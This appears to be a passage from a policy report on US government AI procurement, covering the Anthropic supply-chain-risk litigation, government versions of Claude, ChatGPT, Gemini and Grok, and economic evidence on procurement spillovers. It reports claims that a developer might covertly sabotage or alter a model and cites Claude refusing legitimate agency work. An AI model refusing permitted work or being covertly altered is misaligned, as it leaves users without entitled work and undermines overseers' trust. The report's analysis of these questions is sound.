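She also examined the technical case against Anthropic. Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted sworn evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. To replace it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that many other technology suppliers could do the same, so this was no reason to single out Anthropic.

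Lin held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It gave no sign of having considered less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although department rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

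Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She distinguished between the government acting as a customer and as a sovereign. Courts give officials more latitude in ending contracts or declining to award them. In her view, a permanent ban across the government, combined with a boycott by private companies, went far beyond anything a customer does.

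### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 they refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm," according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

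The judges also described the dispute differently. In the April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they said Anthropic's refusal prompted the exclusion.

At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a remote kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This was a better argument than the one about sabotage, because a supplier that has refused two uses may well refuse a third, and the military would have to plan for that.

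The panel upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Steptoe, the majority reasoned that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that the court would resolve ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The majority also reasoned that the 2018 law does not require hostile intent by the developer, so it was enough that Claude could be a risk.

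The majority pointed to two earlier episodes. In one, researchers at a government agency could not get Claude to answer their questions. In the other, Anthropic described a possible military operation as a breach of its usage terms.

Neither is strong evidence that Claude would fail in combat. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which Lin also considered. That agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The evidence about the operation may concern another incident in Lin's order, in which an Anthropic executive, talking with a software supplier, questioned a use of Claude. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. But the majority asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and even weak evidence can meet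 that test.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as the 2010 law, which would have made the exclusion unlawful.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it first received a letter announcing the determination and did not receive the determination itself until March 19. The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had then been penalized, but saw no proof that the speech caused the penalty. In its view, the Pentagon removed Anthropic because the company had refused a term the department considered essential to national security.

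### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts can both be right about the statutes. The D.C. Circuit held only that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It did not dispute Lin's view that the 2010 law does require one, or her finding that Anthropic had none.

The two rulings conflict on why the government acted. Lin concluded that officials were punishing a critic, while the D.C. Circuit thought they were dropping a supplier over a contract term. This may be partly because the courts judged different measures. Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a boycott, which are hard to explain as a contract dispute. The panel's decision concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain, where a refused term is a more natural explanation. Even so, a company that publicly criticizes a term while refusing it will find it hard to prove in the D.C. Circuit that the criticism led to its exclusion.

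On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the panel's statement in its April order that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case. It cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are too few to support a forecast well, but the split panel and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

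### What a buyer may do to a supplier that refuses a term

The table shows the position on November 20, 2026, before any decision on the rehearing.

| Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Buy from another supplier, or lawfully end the contract | Allowed, even under Lin's ruling |
| Exclude the supplier from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts under the 2018 law | The D.C. Circuit upheld this; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
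| Designate the supplier a risk under the 2010 law | Lin struck this down because she found no basis to suspect sabotage |
| Ban the supplier from all federal agencies in retaliation for its speech | Lin blocked this |
| Forbid contractors from doing any business with the supplier | Lin struck this down; the government conceded that no statute allows it |
| Force the supplier to provide its product under the Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened this but did not do it, so neither court ruled on it |

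The surviving exclusion could extend beyond the Pentagon's direct purchases. Steptoe reports that the department has suggested contractors cannot use Anthropic's products on certain systems, even for work outside government contracts, which may exceed its authority. But by October the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

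These limits restrain a government mainly when it acts openly. Lin noted that the Pentagon has wide discretion over which contractors it hires, so it could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly denying new contracts to companies that work with Anthropic. Those companies might never learn why they lost the work.

Secrecy could also make a formal designation harder to challenge, because the 2010 law restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision. An analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this restriction, but the question mattered little because the government filed its whole record publicly.

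### What the exclusion achieved

Anthropic did not give up its two restrictions. The exclusion under the 2018 law has been in force since March because neither court suspended it. The Pentagon phased Claude out over several months while it moved to other suppliers, and the prospect of losing that business did not change Anthropic's mind. The full boycott, however, lasted only about a month before Lin's injunction, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the restrictions through a year of it.

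The Pentagon got models without Anthropic's restrictions by switching suppliers. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of the move and was deploying OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks with minimal disruption, though he had good reason to make the change sound easy. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. If those reports are right, one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing the company's products, which suggests that an exclusion is hard to maintain when the buyer badly wants what the supplier sells.

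The government's legal arguments also weakened the penalty as an incentive. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid punishment by accepting his term, but the government later told Lin it feared the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term on February 27 would not have spared Anthropic the penalty. Michael's March 4 email suggests that a deal might have ended the dispute in practice, but a supplier has little reason to give in if it expects the buyer to keep treating it as untrustworthy.

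Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Trade associations told her their members feared that the government would treat them similarly, without any findings or process. A group of 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks.

The case probably encouraged other developers to accept the Pentagon's terms, and eight suppliers had agreed to "lawful operational use" by May. But some of them would have agreed without the example. OpenAI signed on February 27, before the formal designation, and Hegseth was boasting of willing vendors three days earlier.

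Much of the industry still opposed the government's methods. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did four technology trade associations. The docket compiled by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists only one outside brief supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

The case may also have discouraged suppliers from disclosing problems. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Michael treated the company's public statements as a sign of hostility. The D.C. Circuit then used Claude's refusals at another agency as evidence against the company. A developer that finds a flaw in its model now has to consider whether telling the government could help officials exclude it. Incident reporting, one of the practices that advocates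 most want to put into contracts, depends on developers being willing to disclose problems.

### Using the same powers for a safety requirement

An agency can enforce a safety condition, such as outside testing, without using either supply-chain law. Lin's ruling doesn't stop it from buying only from companies that accept the condition. The Pentagon could add such a requirement to its existing approval process, in which it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use. Those tests cover the model the Pentagon receives, but it could also ask for evidence of how the developer tests and protects all its models.

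The D.C. Circuit's decision would let an agency go further. If the Pentagon required developers to protect their model weights against theft and tampering, and one company refused, officials could conclude that its models are a risk to military systems, even if the company means no harm. They could then exclude it as a subcontractor too, which would stop it from selling to the Pentagon through an integrator. If they gave reasons, prompt notice and a chance to respond, the panel's reasoning would probably support them. The link to supply-chain risk would also be closer than in Anthropic's case, because tampering can change how a model behaves, whereas a usage restriction doesn't alter the model.

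Other safety practices would be harder to enforce in this way. A model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon is dangerous to the public, but it is not obviously a risk to the Pentagon's systems. Officials might argue that a developer careless about one danger cannot be trusted with another. Lin rejected a similar inference, that a company that behaved in a difficult way might sabotage its product. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer, but its case concerned a term that the Pentagon considered essential to national security.

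People who want government purchasing to promote safety may have mixed interests in the rehearing. If the full court adopts Henderson's view, suppliers will be better protected from exclusion for keeping their own safeguards. But agencies will lose the power to exclude a developer under the 2018 law merely for being careless, since a company that skips its safety tests is not acting maliciously. Agencies could still choose not to buy from such a company.

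Refusing to buy from a developer works only if another developer accepts the government's condition. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it would have no replacement if every leading developer refused to adopt an expensive safety practice.

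## Whether purchase terms reach the products sold to everyone else

A developer that accepts a safety condition will apply it only to government sales if making a separate government product costs less than complying everywhere. Developers don't publish either cost, but they do describe what they change for government customers, which gives a fair idea of when a separate product is cheap to make.

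### The government versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

Anthropic sells civilian agencies its commercial models through a separately hosted product, Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) says the product shares its foundation with Claude Enterprise, the version for large businesses. It runs in an isolated environment inside Palantir's systems, which FedRAMP, the government's cloud-security program, has authorized at its "High" level. The product lacks some commercial features, such as web and mobile access, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*. Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* (2026) says new models usually arrive on the day of their commercial release or within two days.

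Claude Gov, the version for classified work, uses a different model. Anthropic's legal complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, describes it as a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude," meaning an existing model adjusted through further training. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. The monitoring is weaker too. Safeguards on commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, they only record a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, according to the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

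OpenAI has offered the government more than one kind of hosting. Agencies could run an earlier product, ChatGPT Gov, in their own Microsoft cloud, under usage policies like those for OpenAI's other services, according to *ChatGPT Gov ਦੀ ਪੇਸ਼ਕਸ਼*, the announcement on OpenAI's Punjabi site. In April 2026, OpenAI announced FedRAMP authorization at the "Moderate" level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, which lets other software use its models (OpenAI, 2026).

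Agencies get a slightly different version of ChatGPT Enterprise from the one businesses buy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate workspaces, a separate web address for the API, extra access restrictions and fewer features. Web search, for instance, uses stored pages instead of live ones. But agencies get all the "flagship" GPT models available through the commercial API, and OpenAI applies the same data-retention policies.

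Gemini for Government is closer to an ordinary commercial product. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* tells agencies to set up a folder with extra compliance controls and run Google's services inside it. The available models include Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Agencies have to do some of the compliance work themselves. They may need to switch off features that lack authorization, such as memory of a user's earlier activity. A few of these features cannot be switched off, and Google advises agencies to train staff to avoid those.

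xAI offers the government its commercial tools along with custom models for national security and scientific work, according to xAI. In xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), the company promised "government-optimized foundation models" for classified work. It did not explain whether these would be adapted versions of Grok or models trained from scratch. Adaptation seems much more likely, because it is cheaper.

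For everyday government work, developers mostly change the hosting and the features. They offer different models and weaker filters mainly to national security customers.

### Which parts a developer can split

Keeping a separate government version usually gets more expensive the deeper a purchase condition reaches into the product, because changing one layer often means redoing the layers above it. A developer can write a second usage policy without changing the model. If it trains a second base model (the model produced by the main training run), it also has to fine-tune, test and host that model.

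| Part of the product or practice | Can the developer confine a change to government? |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | Very easily, by writing separate terms |
| System instructions (text telling the model how to behave in each conversation) | Very easily, by giving the model different text |
| Filters | Easily, by running different filters for each customer |
| Fine-tuning | At moderate cost, which recurs with each new model |
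| Hosting | At moderate cost, or less if the developer rents an approved environment |
| Base model | Only by training a second one |
| Protection of weights | Not usefully, as long as both versions share a base model |
| Testing before release | Only if the condition covers just the government version or allows an earlier public release |
| Company-wide incident reporting | No, because the duty covers incidents involving any customer |

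Developers can easily set different usage policies for different customers, and Anthropic has done so with an addendum for military and intelligence use, according to Mondaq. They can also easily vary system instructions and filters without changing the model itself. A government that required stricter filters would therefore have little reason to expect them in the commercial product.

A fine-tuned model costs more to maintain. If Anthropic gives every version of Claude Gov the same safety testing as its other models, each version adds a round of tests. The developer also has to adapt its next model to keep the government version up to date. Even so, adapting a model is much cheaper than training a new one.

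Separate hosting is cheaper when a developer can rent it. For Claude for Government, Anthropic uses Palantir's authorized environment and sends the model traffic through Google's, so it did not have to build its own. The authorization therefore appears to put few, if any, requirements on the machines where Anthropic trains its models. An agency could require FedRAMP High for Claude for Government and still have no say in how Anthropic protects the original weights.

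The wording of a condition can determine which layer of a product it affects. Suppose an agency wants a model that will not explain how to make a biological weapon. If the contract specifies only how the model must behave, the developer can add a filter to the government version. If it instead requires removing certain material from the training data, the developer would have to train a second base model or remove the material from the one it sells to everyone. It would probably remove the material for everyone, unless that made the model much less useful to private customers such as biologists.

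A developer has to protect every copy of a model's weights because a thief needs only one. Claude Gov may refuse fewer requests than commercial Claude, but if both come from the same base model, someone who stole the commercial weights would have most of what makes either version valuable. Securing only the government copy would therefore do little to prevent theft.

An agency might require outside testers to examine any model before the agency receives it, but the developer could still release the model to the public before the tests begin and deliver it to the agency a month later. The Pentagon, which demands new models within 30 days of their public release, expects to receive them in this order. To protect the public, a testing condition has to apply before anyone outside the company and its chosen testers gets the model.

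The contract also has to specify which version of the model the testers examine. Tests of the base model can reveal dangerous knowledge that every version shares. But if the testers see only a government version with its own filters and fine-tuning, their results may not apply to the commercial one. The developer might still choose to fix a flaw they find in the shared model, which would also benefit its private customers, even though the contract did not require testing for them.

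A developer cannot limit company-wide incident reporting to the products it sells to the government. If a commercial version of its model attacked a bank's computers, the developer would have to report the attack even if no agency used that version, though private customers might never see the report.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented, and all are annual profits or costs. An agency is considering two requirements. The data-segregation rule would require the developer to keep government data separate from other customers' data. The weight-security standard would require it to protect every copy of any model that shares weights with the government version.

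| | Data segregation | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying everywhere (C_all) | $60 million | $150 million |
| Cost of a separate product (C_sep) | $5 million | $1,050 million |
| Developer's choice if government profit is $40 million | Separate product | Refuse the business |
| Developer's choice if government profit is $200 million | Separate product | Comply everywhere |

The developer can limit data segregation to its government customers cheaply because it only has to set up separate storage for them. Giving every private customer the same arrangement would cost twelve times as much, so the developer provides it only to government customers, whether their business is worth $40 million or $200 million.

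Weight security is hard to confine to a government product because a separate product would need its own base model. The $1,050 million figure assumes $1 billion to train and run that second model and $50 million to protect it. Complying everywhere costs $150 million, partly because the company's own researchers would work more slowly with restricted access to the models. Government business worth $40 million to the developer would not cover that cost, but at $200 million the developer would protect every copy and still keep $50 million.

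Private demand could change the result for data segregation. If selling the same arrangement to banks and hospitals brought in more than $55 million in extra profit, C_all would fall below $5 million and the developer would offer the arrangement to everyone. But it might have done so without the government's rule, in which case the purchase condition contributed little.

A small change in wording could have the opposite effect on weight security. If the standard covered only the copies on government servers, the separate product might cost $30 million instead of $1,050 million. The developer would then accept the condition even at $40 million, and the agency could report that its supplier had complied, even though the commercial copies would be no safer than before.

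Putting both requirements in one contract can also leave the agency with neither. The cheapest way to satisfy both is to separate the data and protect the weights everywhere, which costs $155 million in total. A developer with $40 million at stake would refuse the whole contract, so the agency would lose the data segregation it could have had by asking for that alone. An agency with limited buying power might do better to ask only for the data rule and leave weight security to a larger buyer.

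### One service for government and private customers

Google has had its ordinary commercial service authorized for federal use. In March 2025, *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app* (Rison and Hin, 2025) announced FedRAMP High authorization for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and other office software. Federal agencies and private customers use the same Google infrastructure, which Rison and Hin contrasted with competitors' dedicated government clouds.

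FedScoop's *Google earns FedRAMP High authorization for more than 100 additional commercial services* quotes a Google executive on how the company can serve government and other customers from one cloud: "Instead of having physical separation, we have logical separation [through] encryption." Encryption keeps customers' data apart on shared systems. The General Services Administration also accepts logical separation, according to MeriTalk. If the government had insisted on separate physical machines, Google would have found it much harder to use one cloud for everyone.

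Google intends to extend this approach to the military. Google Cloud has committed to certifying its entire US cloud infrastructure at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon standard for sensitive unclassified data. Gemini for Government already runs on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and Google Cloud (2025) describes the underlying cloud as its "commercial cloud." A security improvement Google made to shared systems for the Pentagon would therefore reach private customers too.

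This is a case of common compliance, but weak evidence that federal buyers raised Google's standards. Rison and Hin attribute the quick authorization to how Google had already designed its service, so complying everywhere probably took little extra work. The requirement may have done more to preserve existing protections than to add new ones.

FedRAMP also leaves out most of the safety practices that matter here. As Anthropic explains, FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and a model is a software component that runs inside one, so a new Claude model can enter the government environment without a separate FedRAMP audit. When FedRAMP began giving some AI services priority in August 2025, it asked for data separation, business features such as single sign-on, and evidence of demand from agencies, but not for testing of models for dangerous capabilities (FedRAMP, 2025).

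Anthropic may be moving toward Google's approach. It is seeking FedRAMP Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise itself, though it has no confirmed date. An outside assessor has attested that Claude Enterprise meets a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information held on private systems, which Anthropic stresses is not a government authorization. The attestation still shows that a developer may bring its commercial product up to a federal standard while selling a separate product to government.

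OpenAI plans to add features to its separate government service and narrow "the gap between FedRAMP and commercial product experiences." This would give agencies more of what businesses already have. Private customers would get the government service's stricter controls only if OpenAI also added them to the commercial one.

A newer, faster FedRAMP process may encourage more companies to sell the government the same product they sell everyone else. It relies more on automated checks and on evidence from how a cloud service already operates, which should make commercial services cheaper to certify. But OpenAI used this process for its separate government environment, so cheaper certification does not by itself lead companies to offer a single product.

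### Looser safeguards for government users

A separate government model can also have fewer safeguards than the public one. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full control of its safeguards.

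While defending its own contract against criticism, OpenAI also claimed that other developers "have reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The California court's account of Claude Gov supports part of this claim, because the monitoring on that version cannot block a request. But Claude Gov still has safety training, so its usage policy is not its only protection.

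Some loosening of safeguards makes sense. A model that refuses to discuss classified documents is of little use to an intelligence analyst, and commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that ordinary safeguards can hinder legitimate public work. Anthropic limits access to Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments, which reduces the risk of misuse by the public but does not prevent misuse by officials.

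Because developers can easily set different filters for different customers, Google can loosen them for the Pentagon and leave them in place for its private customers. That protects the public from some bad purchase terms, but it limits what an agency can learn from tests of the commercial product. A model that passes with its usual filters may behave quite differently once the developer has weakened them or fine-tuned the model to refuse less. To protect both its own users and the public, an agency would have to require tests of the shared base model before that model's first release, and further tests of the version the agency receives.

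## Economic evidence on when purchase requirements spread to private markets

Even when a supplier could limit a requirement to government sales, private customers may start asking for it too. Economists call this a spillover and have studied it mainly in markets for green goods, where governments have attached conditions to their purchases for decades. That research does not cover AI, but it gives some idea of what makes a requirement spread.

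### How government demand affects private buyers

A government that buys more of a product can raise or lower its price for other buyers. The economist Donald Marron argued in *Buying Green* (1997) that the result depends on suppliers' costs. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, government demand raises the price and some private customers stop buying, which economists call crowding out. If unit costs fall as volume grows, government demand can lower the price and attract private customers.

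Suppose the government orders 100 units of a green product. For every $1 increase in the price, suppliers make 20 more units and private customers buy 30 fewer. The price has to rise by $2 to cover the order, so suppliers make 40 more units and private customers buy 60 fewer. In general, if suppliers make *s* more units per dollar and private customers buy *d* fewer, private purchases fall by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of the government's order.

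A government requirement for outside testing of AI models could increase or reduce such testing in the private market. Few people can do it well, so a sudden requirement might draw testers away from work that developers already pay for voluntarily. But testing software costs little to reuse. A $10 million set of tests costs $5 million per developer if two developers split the cost and $2 million if five do.

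Marron later proposed a wider framework in *Greener Public Purchasing as an Environmental Policy Instrument* (2004). Timothy Simcoe of Boston University and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School built on it in *LEED Adopters*, an early draft of their study of green buildings. They added that suppliers may not want to invest in a new standard until they see customers for it, while customers wait until enough suppliers can meet it. A government could end this deadlock by committing to buy to the standard, which gives suppliers a reason to invest.

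Government purchases can also spread a standard by example. Private buyers may first hear of the standard because the government uses it, or trust it more for that reason. But they may also decide that the government is already doing enough and that they don't need to adopt the standard themselves.

If the government accepts everything above a pass mark, a supplier that would have done better may settle for just passing, and the cost of passing may keep other suppliers out. ProMarket's *Green Public Procurement Was Supposed To Reduce Emissions. It's Also Reducing Competition* (2026) reports that government buys about half of US concrete and a quarter of US steel, so a producer that fails an emissions standard loses access to a huge customer. The paperwork and cleaner processes cost a small producer more in proportion to its sales. Requiring every AI developer to pay for the same evaluations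 would have a similar effect on startups.

### Green buildings in California

The most detailed evidence of a spillover comes from California cities. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied cities that required their own new buildings to be green. Most of these policies used LEED, a certification from the nonprofit US Green Building Council that awards points for features ranging from bike racks to the cleanup of polluted land. The policies did not apply to private developers, so any increase in private LEED buildings could be a spillover.

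The researchers collected data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. They counted the private buildings that developers registered for LEED certification, and the architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam. Registration only declares an intention to certify, but certification usually took another two or three years, so counting only certified buildings would have missed many projects.

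Cities with green policies were bigger, richer and more environmentally minded than the others, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They averaged about 144,000 residents, against 25,000 in the others. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped the cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. They dropped any group that did not contain cities both with and without a policy, which left 26 cities with policies and 180 without. They then weighted these cities to make the two sides comparable. The two sides no longer differed significantly in income, education or votes on environmental ballot measures, although the researchers had not matched on these.

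For each year that a policy had been in force, a city had 2.1 more private LEED registrations than its matched cities, a large difference given that the average for the whole period was 7.4. The cities' own registrations rose by 0.56 a year, so the private response was almost four times the direct effect. The number of accredited professionals also grew faster, by about nine a year, though this estimate is less certain.

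A city that wants green public buildings might also give green private projects quicker permits. To check for this, Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 neighboring cities that had no policy of their own with 291 similar cities elsewhere in the state. Officials in the neighboring cities had no such reason to favor LEED. These cities still had 0.15 more private LEED registrations for each year of the policy next door, and 0.7 more accredited professionals. This makes sense because architects and contractors who learn new skills in one city also work in nearby cities.

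People often quote a more impressive figure for these neighbors from the 2012 version of the study, *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, in which private registrations rose by 0.9 from a base of 1.5, or 61%. These numbers are totals for 2001 to 2008, so a typical neighbor gained about one extra green building in eight years. Weaver (2012), in *LEED in Public Buildings Sparks Private-Sector Demand*, reported the change as an increase from 1.5 to 2.4 registrations a year, and the study itself calls the base "1.5 buildings per year," but the average city in the data had only 1.64 private registrations over the whole period.

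### Why private developers followed

Simcoe and Toffel tried to find out how the policies worked. If they had mainly made people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with more Priuses or more green voters, where people would be more interested once they knew about it, but it wasn't. Small cities also didn't benefit most, which they should have if the policies had mainly lowered prices by giving local suppliers more business, because suppliers in small cities were furthest from an efficient size.

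The remaining explanation was the deadlock between developers and building professionals, which can exist only if each side's investment encourages the other's. This effect is hard to measure because a booming, environmentally minded city will have plenty of both kinds of investment even if neither encourages the other. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that change one side's investment and affect the other's only through that change.

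The study estimated the effect of accredited professionals on private LEED registrations by using green policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Those policies encourage architects in the region to get accredited, but presumably give a local developer no other reason to choose LEED. Multiplying the number of nearby professionals by about 2.7 added an estimated 0.56 private registrations to a city's total. To estimate the effect of registrations on accreditation, the study used the amount of new construction in a city, since more construction creates more opportunities for LEED projects. Each private registration led to an estimated three or so more accredited professionals.

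Both effects were positive, so a deadlock was possible. Simcoe and Toffel call this a necessary condition for a deadlock rather than proof of one. The method also assumes that distant policies did not affect developers in some other way. The median distance between a building site and its architect or contractor was 28 miles, and developers may have worked in several cities and learned about LEED in one of them. Suppliers of green materials could have had the same effect as accredited architects. The instrumental-variable result may therefore reflect the growth of a regional green-building industry more than the effect of the exam.

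### What the California study can establish

Matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured. A city council may adopt a green policy because local developers are already becoming interested in green building, and matching cities on Prius counts would not necessarily account for that interest. The neighbor results make this explanation less likely, but neighboring cities can share a political culture or the same developers.

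Comparing the same cities before and after they adopted a policy avoids some of these problems because it removes any fixed differences between cities, but the evidence from this comparison is weaker. The increase in private registrations in the cities with policies was still sizable, at 1.1 more each year, but not statistically significant. With only 26 such cities, the study could easily miss a real effect. The increase in neighboring cities was significant, but professionals there were already getting accredited faster before the policy took effect, perhaps because they had heard it was coming.

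The study counts only registrations, so it doesn't show that the private buildings used less energy. The market was also unusually favorable. LEED buildings could charge 3% to 5% more rent, according to research that Simcoe and Toffel cite, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for the median project. Government paid for 26% of US maintenance and repair construction, a larger share than in any other category except munitions. LEED was also new but already ahead of its rivals. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys little, the standard is mature, or the buyer gets few direct benefits.

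Frontier AI differs most in the government's share. Anthropic expected 2.6% of its revenue to come from public customers, a tenth of the government's share in that construction market.

### Whether suppliers keep a practice after the contract

A spillover lasts longer if suppliers continue the practice when they no longer have to. *The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) studied listed US companies that sold the federal government products made with recycled material between 2007 and 2019. After a company won its first such contract, its emissions per dollar of assets fell by about 5%, and the reduction outlasted the contract. The paper suggests that winners spent more on research and development, which improved their processes.

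The companies' total emissions did not detectably fall, possibly because the winners also grew. Their sales to private customers also rose, so there was no sign that government purchases crowded out private ones. Under the program, agencies also had to buy the product with the most recycled content practicable, which gave suppliers a reason to exceed a minimum. This is some support for using safety as a scoring factor in AI purchases.

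The effects were stronger for smaller companies and for those that depended more on green government sales, which is less encouraging for anyone hoping to influence the largest AI developers.

In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller found even more persistence in a different kind of requirement. He studied a 1965 executive order that required federal contractors to make active efforts to hire minorities. Companies with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a yearly plan for every workplace, including those that did no government work. The requirement applied to the whole company, much like a requirement that an AI developer protect its model weights everywhere.

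Miller used data from 1978 to 2004 and compared workplaces as their companies became or stopped being contractors. The Black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the rule first applied. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after a company stopped being a contractor.

To test whether the hope of another contract explained the increase, Miller compared former contractors that later won one with those that did not. The increase was about the same in both groups. He thinks companies had invested in better ways of screening applicants, such as job tests and trained recruiters, and kept using them because they worked. His data do not rule out other explanations, such as new Black employees referring their friends.

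Other researchers disagree about whether the rule had much effect in the first place. Miller reports that an earlier study by Fidan Ana Kurtulus implied an immediate gain of less than 0.1 points, which disappeared within four years. He argues that such comparisons understate the effect because they treat former contractors as if the rule had never applied to them. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a Census Bureau working paper, challenges Miller's result more seriously. It applied his approach to data from 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on any minority group. Companies just above the $50,000 threshold did no better than those just below it, and even random audits made no difference.

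The working paper attributes its finding to weak enforcement. Officials reviewed only about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004, according to Miller, so a company could write its plan and change little else. The two studies mostly cover different years and can both be right. A contract may permanently change a company that builds something to comply, but have no effect on one that only fills in a form.

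An AI developer that hired an evaluation team and built testing tools to win a contract would probably keep them, at least if they also helped it find faults that annoyed paying customers. It would have less reason to keep delaying each release by a month, because every delay brings a new cost and produces nothing the developer can reuse.

### Section 508 and accessible technology

Tillipman cites Section 508, the accessibility law for federal technology purchases, as a precedent for purchase requirements spreading to private markets. She credits it with the spread of both accessible products and the documents that describe them.

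Documents prepared for government buyers can plausibly spread to other buyers. In 2001, after enforceable accessibility standards took effect, a technology trade association and the General Services Administration produced a common template in which vendors describe how far a product meets each requirement. Universities and state governments now routinely ask for it, and a vendor that has filled it in once can send it to anyone with almost no extra work.

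It is much harder to establish that Section 508 made private products more accessible. The law applied to all federal agencies at about the same time, so unlike with California's cities, there is no obvious group of similar vendors to compare. Other pressures were growing at the time. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body, had published accessibility guidelines in 1999, disabled customers sued companies under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and other governments adopted their own rules. Some vendors had been working on accessibility long before 2001.

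WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, scanned the home pages of a million popular websites in 2025 and found detectable errors on about 95% of them. Most of those sites belong to organizations that never sold technology to the government, so this doesn't show that Section 508 failed with its own suppliers. It does suggest that suppliers' skills and documents were not enough to get other organizations to make their sites accessible. Federal agencies also often fall short of the standards.

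Section 508 is therefore a fairly good precedent for a required document spreading to private buyers, but whether it also spread better products is unproven. Vendors usually complete the template themselves, and a buyer may never check it. If AI developers had to give agencies a report on their safety testing, banks and hospitals would probably ask for a copy, but the report could be either a careful investigation or marketing material.

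### The OSI networking mandate

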